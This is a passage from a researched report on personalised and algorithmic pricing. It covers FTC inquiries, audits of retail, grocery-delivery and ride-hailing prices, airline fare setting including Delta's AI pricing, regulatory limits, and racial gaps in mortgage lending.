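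The new orders could produce much better evidence than the first ones, because a seller knows what each customer paid and which data it used to set the price, whereas an intermediary may know only what its software recommends. But the first study took about six months to produce preliminary findings, and at that pace the new inquiry would publish nothing before late April 2027.

Some of these companies had already denied related practices. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a Reuters report from August 2025 that Delta had assured US lawmakers it would not use AI to personalise fares. Lawmakers had feared that doing so would raise each passenger's fare to their "pain point". After introducing digital price tags, Walmart and the supermarket chain Kroger denied planning "surge pricing", the New York Times reported in October 2024. Amazon's denial over its DVD prices in 2000 is an older example.

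A company's denial may be true without ruling out personalised pricing. A supermarket can honestly deny surge pricing, which is a form of dynamic pricing, and still send each loyalty-card holder different discounts. A company might also deny setting individual prices because it sets them for small groups, or because it personalises coupons but not list prices. To test a denial, an investigator would need the company's record of what each customer paid after discounts, along with the data its software used.

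Even with such records, the FTC could not estimate how common personal pricing is from nine companies it picked itself. They are large, and most sell through apps or websites that make personal prices easy to set. For a reliable estimate, the agency would have to demand the same records from a random sample of sellers, including some that nobody suspects of personal pricing.

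## Evidence from outside: tests of shops, delivery apps and ride services

The FTC can order a company to hand over its pricing records, but researchers and journalists usually have to audit the company from outside by comparing the prices it shows different people. They can find two prices for the same product fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out why the prices differ.

### How an audit works

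Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pram shop charges more to people who have bought a cot. She sets up two accounts with the same browser, location and browsing history, and buys a cot with one of them. She then searches for the same pram from both accounts at the same time. The shop shows a price of $340 to the account that bought the cot and $300 to the other.

The shop may have used the cot purchase to set the price. It may instead have been showing random prices to learn about demand, as Amazon said it did with DVDs in 2000. Or stock may have run low, leading the shop to raise the price for everyone a second before the first account's request arrived. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor adds a third account, identical to the one without the cot purchase.

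| What the shop is doing | Account with cot | Account without | Its twin | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the price as stock runs low | $340 | $300 | $300 or $340 | All see $340 |
| Testing random prices | $340 | $300 | $300 or $340 | Same as before |
| Personalising the price | $340 | $300 | $300 | Same as before |

Repeating the search an hour later rules out the stock change. The random test is harder to rule out, because a site may keep each visitor in the same test group. If there are two groups of equal size, the twin has an even chance of seeing $300, which would look like personalisation however often the auditor repeated the search. The auditor can solve this by using more accounts. With ten accounts of each kind, the chance that a random test shows $340 to all ten with a cot and $300 to all ten without is about one in a million.

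Auditors usually check many products at once. If two identical accounts see different prices for 2% of products, that percentage measures the noise. If two accounts that differ only in whether they have bought a cot see different prices for 7%, the purchase probably explains about five of those seven percentage points, though the auditor can't tell which products those are.

### The first large audits

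*Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) describes a browser extension that let shoppers report prices they found suspicious. In three months of use, it found persistent price differences between locations. The study had no twin accounts to measure noise, but Hannak, Soeller and colleagues included them in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014).

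Researchers paid 300 Americans $1 each to search 16 sites, made up of ten large retailers and six travel agents. Each search passed through the researchers' server in Boston, which simultaneously sent two identical searches without cookies. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had a different price for the participant. Nine sites personalised prices or rankings to some degree, and a few price gaps were large. One participant was shown a hotel room at $633, while both searches without cookies returned a price of $565. The researchers couldn't tell which trait had caused the difference, because real people differ in too many ways.

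Researchers created accounts that differed in a single trait, such as the browser or a history of booking expensive hotels. Cheaptickets and Orbitz took an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels for customers who logged in. Travelocity took about $15 off a similar share of hotels for people browsing on Apple mobile devices. Home Depot showed Android users different prices on about 6% of products, but the average difference was only 41 cents. Most of the experiments found no personalisation.

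Tests of Expedia show why an audit needs pairs of identical accounts. The two accounts in one pair never got matching results, yet each consistently matched some unrelated account. An account that deleted its cookies after every search moved at random between three sets of results. Expedia was assigning visitors to test groups, and two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the page. The company confirmed that it ran such tests. An auditor who had compared only one Firefox user with one Safari user could easily have attributed the difference to the browser.

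Official tests in Europe found even less personalised pricing. A paper published by the OECD (2018) lists British tests in 2012 and 2017 that found no personalised prices, and a 2014 French report that found none based on a visitor's IP address. The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) covered 160 websites in eight countries and found that 61% personalised the order in which they listed products, ranging from 36% of sites selling televisions to 92% of those selling airline tickets. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was below 1.6%.

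Differences that small and rare could be noise. The Commission also warned that its method might miss more advanced personalisation. Sites can also steer customers through rankings. Orbitz had earlier listed expensive hotels higher for some Mac users, but dropped the practice after a month. Priceline reordered hotels according to what a customer had clicked on or booked, but Hannak and colleagues found no link between the new order and price.

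### Prices that depend on location

The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, asked visitors to its website for their postcode before quoting a price for online tutoring. Four Harvard students collected its quotes for 32,989 postcodes. According to their paper, *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* (2015), one package cost $2,760 in 74% of postcodes, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in 8%.

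Journalists at ProPublica repeated the test and compared the prices with census data. Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* (2015), found that Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as other people to be quoted one of the higher prices for the top package, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400. Income did not explain the whole gap, since the ratio was 2.2 in areas below the national median income and 1.4 in areas above it.

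Princeton Review replied that its prices reflected its costs and local competition, since tutors typically lived near their students. Economists would call only the response to competition price discrimination, and quotes alone can't show how much each factor contributed. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that some of the pricing regions spanned several states, so these were not personal prices. It also mentions that in 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office retailer Staples varied its online prices by postcode. Staples seemed to charge more where a rival's shop was far away, and people in poorer areas tended to see the higher prices.

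The Princeton Review was unusually easy to test because its quote depended on one detail that anyone could type in. Websites that infer a visitor's location from an IP address are harder to test. In January 2025 the news site SFGate reported that hotel booking sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in some other cities. Boing Boing's *San Franciscans pay hundreds more for hotel rooms* (2025) gives the most striking example, a Manhattan room offered at $829 a night to visitors from San Francisco and $318 to those from Phoenix and Kansas City.

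A gap of $511 is far larger than most that Hannak and colleagues found, and their audit could not have detected it because they sent every search from Boston. But one room is weak evidence about an industry, and hotel sites change prices often and run random tests. Several simultaneous searches from each city, repeated over a few days, would show whether the price depended on location. One of the Harvard students, Christian Haigh, had looked for such differences in hotel prices in 2015 and found little before he studied tutoring prices.

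The case of the US retailer Target is better documented. Around 2019, the Minneapolis television station KARE 11 found that some prices in Target's app changed when a customer walked into the store. Anyone could check this with one phone, because only the customer's location had to change.

California prosecutors read the story, investigated and sued. According to 13News Now, which carried KARE 11's report, they accused Target of charging customers more than its advertised prices. They also said its website and app switched prices at the store without clearly saying whether a price applied online or in the shop. The prosecutors called this false advertising and unfair competition. They did not accuse Target of setting prices by a customer's income, habits or past purchases, though people often cite the case as an example of personalised pricing.

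Target settled in March 2022 without admitting liability and paid $5 million in civil penalties. The judgment barred it from using a phone's location to switch app prices and required the app to show where each price applied, according to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office. Target also had to check at least 400 prices a week in every California store, according to the judgment attached to *Settlement* (2022), a notice from CDFA, the state agriculture department that oversees weights and measures. Target said most of the problems in California came from promotional signs that staff had not taken down in time. Shops may still charge different prices online and in store.

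### Instacart's price tests

Instacart delivers groceries from many American supermarket chains. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart showed everyone the same prices. Volunteers joined a video call, or in one test met in a room, and put the same 18 to 20 items from one store into their baskets at the same time. Then they sent in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent complete and correct data, covering three Safeway and two Target stores.

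Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for a basket varied by about 7%, which the organisations said could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much more only if it always saw the most expensive basket and was compared with one that always saw the cheapest.

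Personal data probably did not cause these price differences. The researchers compared prices by shoppers' age, race, gender and income and, in the Target tests, by how often they used Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. Shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone was in one of seven groups, with totals from $81.24 to $86.78. Expedia's random test groups had produced a similar pattern. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data.

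The audit can't fully confirm this, because it had usable data from only about 40 shoppers per store. The researchers could have missed a small effect of income, or a larger effect of something they didn't ask about. Instacart says on its website that its tools can target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store.

Shoppers also saw different discounts on products that had the same price for everyone. At one Safeway, everyone saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Not every retailer chose to take part in the tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

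Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, 13 days after the findings came out. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands may still test different discounts on different customers. Instacart had said that brands may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts, so two shoppers could still pay different amounts for the same eggs, and personal data might now be the reason.

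### Uber and Lyft

Ride fares are harder to audit than grocery prices because they change from one moment to the next. An earlier study of Chicago fares by Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan found that trips linked to poorer and nonwhite neighbourhoods cost more. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on the demographics of neighbourhoods. Such a pattern can make minority passengers pay more even if the app has no data about them, for example if fewer drivers work nearby. The pattern does not show that the app would quote different fares to two people on the same corner.

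In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports tested this more directly by having 174 volunteers price the same rides, generally within six minutes of each other. Its report, *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), found several prices on every route. On the 30 routes that volunteers priced remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%.

Both companies denied personalising base fares (fares before discounts). Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that the company's prices can change within seconds, while screenshots show the time only to the minute. It adds that imprecise GPS can give two phones that are side by side different pickup points, and that dozens of simultaneous requests may look like a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers behind the 2014 audit of shopping sites, doubted that a few dozen people could have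 moved prices so much. Consumer Reports acknowledged that it had not controlled for driver supply or traffic, and did not dispute the companies' denials about base fares.

Discounts explain much of the gap. When 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare in Phoenix at 5:47 p.m., their base fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a spread of roughly 9%. Their discounted prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a spread of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 people saw base fares of about $13 or $15 within the same minute, but final prices as low as $2.28. Uber and Lyft acknowledge using personal data to choose who gets discounts. Many of their customers therefore get personalised prices in the ordinary sense, even if base fares depend only on the market.

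These discounts have become more common. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analyzed about 20 million rides and found advertised discounts on 1.9% of Lyft rides in 2023 and 21.25% in 2025. On Uber, the share of discounted rides rose from 8.5% to 11.67%.

Some of the discounts may not have been real. One volunteer in Florida saw a fare of $65.95 beside a crossed-out $82.08, while 40 others on the route saw almost exactly $65.95. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of advertised discounts to be fake in this way. Uber replied that prices on a route change from moment to moment, so a real discount on an expensive trip can lower the fare to what others pay. It also said that the words "Fares lower than usual", which this volunteer saw with the crossed-out price, compare the fare with past fares and do not advertise a discount. That would explain why her fare matched everyone else's,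 but many passengers would surely read it as a discount.

A popular claim is that Uber charges more when a passenger's phone battery is low. It goes back to a 2016 radio interview with Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research. Chen said that people with low batteries were more willing to accept surge fares, but that Uber did not use this to set prices. In its 2026 statement, Uber again denied using battery level or phone model.

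Comparing one fully charged phone with one nearly empty one would not show whether battery level affects fares, because the volunteers in Atlanta saw base fares 16% apart within the same minute. A proper test would need many phones at each battery level, all in one place and on accounts with similar histories. Uber's patents describe using a phone's sensors to record how a customer walks, types and holds the device. But companies patent many things they never use, so the patents show what Uber has considered but are weak evidence of how it sets fares.

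### What auditors can't observe

A customer never sees the price the company would have shown her if it had ignored her data. Another person's price is only a substitute, because that person has a different history and may have asked a second later. Only the company can calculate the missing price, by running her request through its model again without her data.

Auditors can create accounts that differ in one trait, but such accounts have little history. To build some, Hannak and colleagues spent a week clicking on and reserving hotel rooms and rental cars, later cancelling the reservations. They didn't attempt this with ordinary shops, where they would have had to buy goods and return them. They also left out coupons, which Instacart, Uber and Lyft now use widely. A delivery or ride app may have years of a real customer's orders on record. An auditor studying prices based on those orders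 needs real customers willing to log in and share what they see. Such volunteers are hard to find in large numbers and differ in many ways besides the trait being tested.

An audit that finds no personalised pricing is weak evidence that a company charges everyone the same. Hannak and colleagues wrote that they could identify personalisation but not prove its absence, because a site might respond to a trait they had not tested.

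Sharing the data also risks identifying the volunteers. In its statement of 16 June 2026, Uber complained that it could not match the partial, anonymised data from Consumer Reports to its own records. Nine days later it wrote that it had used those data to re-identify the volunteers, and pointed out three errors. One volunteer had accidentally checked prices for a more expensive type of ride. When Consumer Reports removed that person's five quotes, the median gap fell from 49.8% to the 42.4% it now reports.

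The correction made the audit more accurate, and it supports Uber's complaint that the measure depends heavily on a few extreme prices. But it also shows that volunteers may not stay anonymous to the company being tested, since Uber could look up what each of them had requested. Consumer Reports still could not see how Uber had set any of the fares. Uber calls the factors behind its prices "sensitive intellectual property", and Lyft says its factors are proprietary, though the FTC's October orders may give the agency access to them.

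## Airline fares

Passengers in the same row of an aircraft have often paid very different fares. Airlines were varying fares decades before they could track anyone online, by attaching conditions to cheap tickets and limiting how many they sold. They still use both methods, so anyone looking for personalised fares has to distinguish them from fares that differ for these reasons.

### Fare classes and conditions

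An airline divides the seats in one cabin into fare classes, or "buckets", each with its own price and rules. A cheap class may require the traveller to book two or three weeks ahead or stay over a Saturday night, and may not allow refunds. A family planning a holiday can usually meet these conditions, but a consultant whose client calls on Monday about a Wednesday meeting cannot, so she buys a ticket in a more expensive class and her employer pays.

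This is mostly second-degree price discrimination, so the airline doesn't need to know who is travelling on business.

### Littlewood's rule

Leisure travellers tend to book before business travellers and could fill the plane, so the airline has to decide how many seats to hold back for people who will pay more. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC gave the standard rule for this in 1972.

Suppose the low fare is $150 and the high fare is $400. The airline expects demand for the high fare to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. If it sells one more seat at the low fare, it gets $150 for certain. If it holds the seat back, it gets $400, but only if enough business travellers turn up to need that seat. It should keep protecting seats until the two choices are worth the same:

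P(D > y) = low fare / high fare = 150/400 = 0.375

D is the number of people who will want the high fare, and y is the number of seats to protect for them. A normal variable has a 37.5% chance of being more than 0.32 standard deviations above its mean, so y = 60 + 0.32 × 20, or about 66. Holding back the 66th seat brings in about $153 on average, slightly more than the $150 low fare. Holding back the 67th brings in about $145, so the airline should sell that seat at the low fare.

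On a plane with 150 seats, the airline would offer 84 at the low fare and hold the other 66 for passengers who pay the higher fare. If it instead sold seats to whoever came first, and leisure travellers took them all, the flight would bring in $22,500. Holding back the 66 seats raises that to about $34,500 on average, even though about 11 of them fly empty.

The rule assumes that there are only two fare classes and that all low-fare customers book first. For more classes, airlines use extensions such as Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, which compares the fare in each class with what the airline might earn by holding the seat for more expensive classes.

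### Why a fare can change within minutes

If someone buys the 84th and last cheap seat at 9:00, a visitor who arrives at 9:02 sees $400, whoever she is. The fare can also fall. If a rival adds a flight and the airline cuts its forecast of business demand from 60 to 50, the rule protects 56 seats instead of 66, and ten more seats become available at $150.

The fare can also depend on the number of travellers. If only one seat remains at the low fare, a person searching for two tickets will usually see the higher fare for both. Thrifty Traveler, a website about cheap flights, describes this as the usual reason couples pay more per ticket than people travelling alone.

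Many travellers believe that airlines raise a fare when someone searches for it twice. Ordinary price changes would give many people that impression. If a fare rises once a day on average, at an unpredictable time, and 10,000 people each check it twice, an hour apart, about 400 of them will see it go up and may conclude that the airline recognised them.

### How well airlines set fares

Economists often assume that a firm sets prices to maximise profit. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, used internal data from a large US airline and found that this assumption described the airline badly. Separate departments for network planning, pricing and revenue management each supplied inputs to the Expected Marginal Seat Revenue formula. An earlier version of the paper reports that the departments coordinated poorly, used persistently biased forecasts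 and ignored how the price of one ticket affects sales of another.

Biased forecasts can be expensive. If the airline in the example expected 80 business travellers instead of 60, it would protect 86 seats, and more of them would fly empty. But correcting one department's errors had little effect on the market, because the other departments' errors remained.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated the fares that the airline would charge if it acted as a single, rational decision-maker, and found that the combined gains of the airline and its passengers fell. Since the airline should earn at least as much by pricing rationally, passengers would lose more than the airline gained. Better software could therefore harm passengers by setting the existing fares more profitably, even without using personal data.

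*Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (Aryal, Murry and Williams, 2021) examined what airlines could do if they knew why each passenger was travelling. It combined fare data with a survey of passengers' reasons for travel, and modelled airlines with no competitor on a route. Existing fares achieved about 77% of the greatest possible combined gain for airlines and passengers. Most of the shortfall arose because airlines could not observe what each passenger would pay, and uncertainty about future demand accounted for much less.

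If airlines could tell business travellers from leisure travellers and charge them different fares, the combined gain would rise, but business travellers would be worse off. The study does not show whether airlines can reliably identify business travellers or what would happen on routes where airlines compete.

### Looking for fares based on browsing

In *Crying Wolf?* (2014), Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues tested the popular belief about cookies. For three weeks they checked the fares of 25 airlines using dozens of artificial user profiles, which differed in details such as browser and browsing history. They found no systematic price discrimination, but some airlines changed their fares so often that the researchers had trouble identifying the cause of any particular difference.

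The test is now 12 years old, and its artificial profiles had no history of buying tickets. An airline that knows how often a loyalty-scheme member flies, and what she has paid, has much better information than a cookie provides.

Levine (2026), in *JetBlue Surveillance Pricing Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*, describes a proposed class action, Phillips v. JetBlue, in which passengers allege that the airline's website tracks travellers and feeds their data into pricing algorithms, so that two people may see different fares for the same seat. JetBlue denies this. The airline said in October that it does not use personal information or web-browsing history to set individual prices, according to Durbin (2026) in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share*.

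To prove the allegation, the plaintiffs would need JetBlue's own records of the data it used to set fares, which they might obtain if a court lets the case proceed. Trackers on the website would not be enough, since companies commonly use them for advertising.

### Higher fares for people travelling alone

In May 2025 Thrifty Traveler found that American, Delta and United were charging some solo travellers more per ticket than people booking together. These are three of its examples, all for one-way domestic flights:

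| Route | Airline | One traveller | Two travellers, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Peoria | United | $269 | $181 |
| Charlotte to Fort Myers | American | $422 | $266 |
| Chicago to Lexington | American or United | $214 | $108 |

On the Peoria flight, a search for two people showed a cheaper fare class that a search for one did not. United's published rules for that class required each traveller to have a companion aged 15 or over in the same cabin for the whole trip. The lower fare for two was not the usual effect of seats running out, which makes a larger group pay more.

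Thrifty Traveler looked through hundreds of fares and found that airlines charged solo travellers more only on some routes. It found no examples on Alaska, JetBlue or Southwest. None of the three airlines that did charge solo travellers more explained why. Thrifty Traveler guessed that they wanted to charge business travellers more, since these often fly alone and don't pay for their own tickets. One of its readers objected that a parent travelling with a small child is probably on holiday and short of money, yet would not get the cheaper fare because the child is too young to count as a companion.

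Many readers were angry at the idea of a penalty for being single, though the airlines could have called the scheme a discount for couples. Fortune (2025) reported that Delta and United had removed the higher solo fares by 3 June, a few days after the story appeared.

The airlines needed to know only how many people were travelling, which customers enter themselves. Anyone could therefore detect the practice easily by running two searches and reading the fare rules. An airline that used loyalty account data to recognise business travellers could charge them more without leaving such clear evidence.

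### Delta and Fetcherr

In November 2024 Delta told investors that it wanted to change how it set fares, a plan that Leff (2026) explains in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* on his travel blog. Traditionally, one group at an airline sets a grid of fares and another decides which fare classes stay open. Delta wanted to combine these tasks in "offer management", which would generate one price for each shopping request. Its president at the time, Glen Hauenstein, described the AI as a "super analyst" that worked continuously.

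Delta began testing software from the Israeli company Fetcherr. In July 2025, Delta told investors that AI was pricing about 3% of its domestic fares and that it planned to reach 20% by the end of the year, according to Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025).

Three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner, wrote to Delta on 21 July and accused it of planning to set individual fares (U.S. Senate, 2025). They quoted Hauenstein as saying that the technology could predict "the amount people are willing to pay" for premium products, and Fetcherr's chief executive as saying that it was trained on "all the data we can get our hands on".

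Neither remark shows that Delta was setting individual fares. Any forecast of demand predicts what people will pay, and "all the data" could mean millions of anonymous bookings. The senators also repeated a claim from Fetcherr's website that AI could raise aviation profits by up to $4.4 trillion a year, which is several times the revenue of all the world's airlines.

Lina Khan has warned that an airline might charge a passenger more because it knew a relative had died. But a mourner who books the day before a funeral already pays the higher fare for late bookings, even if the airline doesn't know about the death. Leff argues that competition would protect a passenger charged more because of a death, since a rival could profit by undercutting the airline. That would help only if a rival flew there in time and still had seats.

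Delta (2025) replied on 31 July that it had never used individual prices based on personal data, was not testing them and had no plans to use them. It said that Fetcherr received no personal information and that the software used aggregated data to forecast demand for particular routes and flights. According to Delta, the software recommended both fare increases and cuts, and its analysts oversaw the recommendations. Delta also said that customers could compare fares without signing in, and that it published its fares and their rules several times a day through ATPCO, a company that distributes them for airlines.

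Published fares are only partial reassurance, because they show what each class costs but not which classes the airline opens for a traveller's search, and her price depends on both. The solo fares showed that an airline can open different classes to different customers without breaking its published rules. Delta denied using personal data to do this, but the published fares alone could not prove that the denial was true.

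On 5 November, 24 members of the House of Representatives complained that Delta had not answered any of the senators' substantive questions. This complaint was too harsh, since Delta had described some of the data it used and what the software did, but it had not said which routes were involved, how many passengers saw the new fares or what the 20% measured. The U.S. House of Representatives letter (2025) also quoted Hauenstein as saying that fares would be tailored to "that flight, on that time, to you, the individual".

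The House members cited a study for the claim that individual pricing raises airline revenue by up to 5%, but its title, *Dynamic Price Competition*, refers to prices that change over time. Their most useful questions were how Delta defined "personal data" and whether it used any data, "whether 'personal' or not", to set individual prices.

Delta's denial depends on its definition of personal data. Leff lists facts that an airline could use without knowing anything about a passenger's private life, such as her device, her loyalty status, her searches during that visit to the website and whether she came through a company's travel portal. Delta might say that some of these are not personal data, but a fare based on them could still be close to the most she would pay. Leff also accuses Delta of not answering whether it intended to personalise fares in the future. Delta's letter did deny having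 such plans, so the definition is the larger weakness in its denial.

By late 2026 Delta's public position had not changed. In the prepared remarks for the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Delta's executives did not mention Fetcherr or say whether AI was now pricing 20% of domestic fares. Around August its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on a podcast that AI might raise Delta's profit margin from 10% to 15% over several years. In the remarks quoted in Leff's post, Bastian talked mainly about cutting costs, and on revenue he mentioned only better management of "different buckets", which are ordinary fare classes. The post's headline nevertheless connects the higher margin to a different price for every passenger.

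Delta repeated its denial in October, when the FTC ordered it to supply information. Companies that received these orders had 45 days from receipt to respond, James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. In December, customers filed a proposed class action alleging that Delta uses AI to create individual fares, according to Sachs (2026) in *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI*.

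### Offers built for one traveller

A technical standard called the New Distribution Capability makes individual offers easier to sell through travel agents. Under the older system, an airline publishes its fares and reports which classes are open, and a distributor such as Sabre or Amadeus combines the two for the agent. With the new standard, an agent can send a request directly to the airline, including a loyalty number if the traveller agrees. The airline replies with an offer made for that request, which might combine the fare with a checked bag and extra legroom.

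The airlines' trade association, IATA, asked the US government to approve the standard in 2013. Distributors and travel agents objected that airlines could use age, marital status or the reason for a trip to charge each passenger more. They could also lose business themselves, since the standard would help airlines deal directly with customers.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2014) tentatively approved the standard, on condition that travellers could still get a fare without identifying themselves. IATA (2014) announced in August that the final approval left this decision unchanged. The department observed that fares already varied widely, but generally because of the trip rather than the traveller. It would not assume that every kind of customised price would be harmful.

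The department expected anonymous shopping to help guard against unfair prices, because officials and travellers could compare an anonymous fare with a personal one. This comparison would expose an airline that charged a loyal customer $340 while showing strangers $300, but not one that raised the anonymous fare to $340 and then offered most members "discounts" of $10 to $40. The discounted fares would look like bargains, though nobody would pay less than the old $300.

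Edward Hasbrouck, a consumer advocate, argued that personal fares were illegal because airlines had to charge the prices in their published tariffs. The department disagreed. Congress had ended the filing of domestic tariffs with the government in 1978, and the department had since exempted airlines from filing on many international routes. On the department's reading, the law does not require US airlines to charge only published domestic fares, so Delta's publication of its fares through ATPCO gives less protection than it appears to.

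### Who may regulate fares

The FTC can study how airlines set fares, but it can do little about what it finds because section 5 of the FTC Act, its main power against unfair or deceptive practices, excludes airlines. The Department of Transportation has a similar power over airlines. It can also act against unreasonably discriminatory prices, but only on international flights.

In its 2014 order the department said that airlines may not discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability or several other traits. It had not objected to lower fares for families, companions or companies with travel contracts. It left open whether airlines could lawfully set prices by income, marital status or the purpose of a trip. Aryal, Murry and Williams found that pricing by the purpose of a trip would let airlines raise total welfare at business travellers' expense. The solo fares were formally companion fares,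 which the department had accepted, but airlines may have been using solo travel as a proxy for business travel, and the order had not settled whether they could price on that basis.

States have even less power to regulate fares. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars them from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In Morales v. Trans World Airlines (1992), the Supreme Court read these words broadly and stopped states from using their consumer laws against airlines' fare advertisements. Leff concludes that the new state laws on personalised pricing can't apply to airlines, and the wording of the act supports him.

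Passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own promises. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in American Airlines v. Wolens (1995) because the airline had chosen the terms itself. In July 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn let two customers sue JetBlue for breach of contract over refunds of security fees on cancelled tickets, according to Law360's *JetBlue Flyers' TSA Securities Fees Suit Not Preempted*. But Delta and JetBlue gave their assurances about personal data in a letter to senators and statements to the press, and a court might not treat those as part of a passenger's contract.

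The Department of Transportation would not need a contract to act against an airline. It said in 2014 that an airline breaks federal law if it violates its own privacy policy on sharing or storing personal information. If an airline publicly and falsely denied using personal data to set fares, the department could probably also treat the denial as deceptive, but it would first have to find out which data the airline had used.

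## Loans and insurance: what customer records show

Lenders and insurers may legally charge each customer a different price, and customers expect them to. Regulators also hold unusually good records of what these firms do. In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications, including each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the loan. Since 2018 the reports have also covered interest rates and more facts about the applicant's credit. Many states require car insurers to file their pricing plans, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can collect records of individual policies.

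Some of these records also show whether a borrower defaulted or a driver made a claim, so researchers can check whether customers who paid more were also riskier. Outside tests of shops and airlines can't reveal what a customer went on to cost the firm.

### Who is refused a mortgage

US lenders refuse Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Much of the difference disappears when researchers compare applicants with similar finances. Stephen Popick, an economist at the bank regulator FDIC, found that credit factors, the lender's characteristics, and the time and place of the loan explained about 70% of the gap for conventional mortgages. The remaining gap was 2 to 3 percentage points, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*.

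*The role of race in mortgage application denials*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimated that lenders were 2.9 percentage points more likely to refuse a Black applicant than a similar white one. Lenders refused only 3.0% of white applicants in the sample, so this gap nearly doubles the risk of refusal. The gap was 2.2 points for Asian applicants and 1.5 points for Latino applicants.

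The unexplained gap could come from prejudice or from something the lender knew that the records leave out. Online lenders offer a partial test because they automate more of the process, which leaves less room for a loan officer's prejudice. The ABA Banking Journal describes a study that found more unexplained refusals of minority applicants at online lenders than at traditional ones, the opposite of what we would expect if loan officers' prejudice caused the gap. The study attributes most of the disparity to differences in risk. But an automated system can also disadvantage a group through proxies, so the result is evidence only against prejudice by loan officers.

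### Interest rates when the lender bears no risk

Interest rates allow a clearer test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies, buy many mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default. Their charge for this risk depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, default risk gives the lender no reason to charge one more than the other.

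Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this reasoning and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk. The gap was largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They found a similar gap in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), and estimated that the differences cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

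Online lenders did not reliably close the gap. Bartlett and colleagues found that disparities at online lenders were similar to those at other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On FHA loans, they were smaller in 2009–2015, and again in 2018–2019 for borrowers who were refinancing. By contrast, a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found little or no gap in loan terms at online lenders. The National Mortgage Professional headline *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* overstates the case, because Bartlett and colleagues found no clear reduction on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

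Comparing interest rates alone can mislead, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. The economists Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued that minority borrowers with FHA loans may pay higher rates partly because they buy fewer points. Popick modelled rates and points together and still found a gap.

If default risk does not explain the remaining gap, lenders may be charging some borrowers more because those borrowers compare fewer offers. The mortgage records can't confirm this because they show the offer a borrower accepted but not how many others she looked at.

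### What a more accurate model does

Lenders have long predicted default with logistic models, which add up a weight for each fact about the borrower. Machine-learning methods can find more complicated patterns. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked which borrowers would gain if lenders switched to them.

The researchers linked HMDA records to repayment records for 9.4 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013, and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They fitted a logistic model and a random forest, neither of which used race, to 70% of the loans and tested both on the rest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits borrowers into smaller and smaller groups, for example by income and then by credit score.

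The random forest predicted defaults only slightly better. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, it ranked the defaulter as riskier 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a flexible version of the logistic model. But in an earlier version of the study, which its authors summarised on VoxEU, switching to the random forest lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

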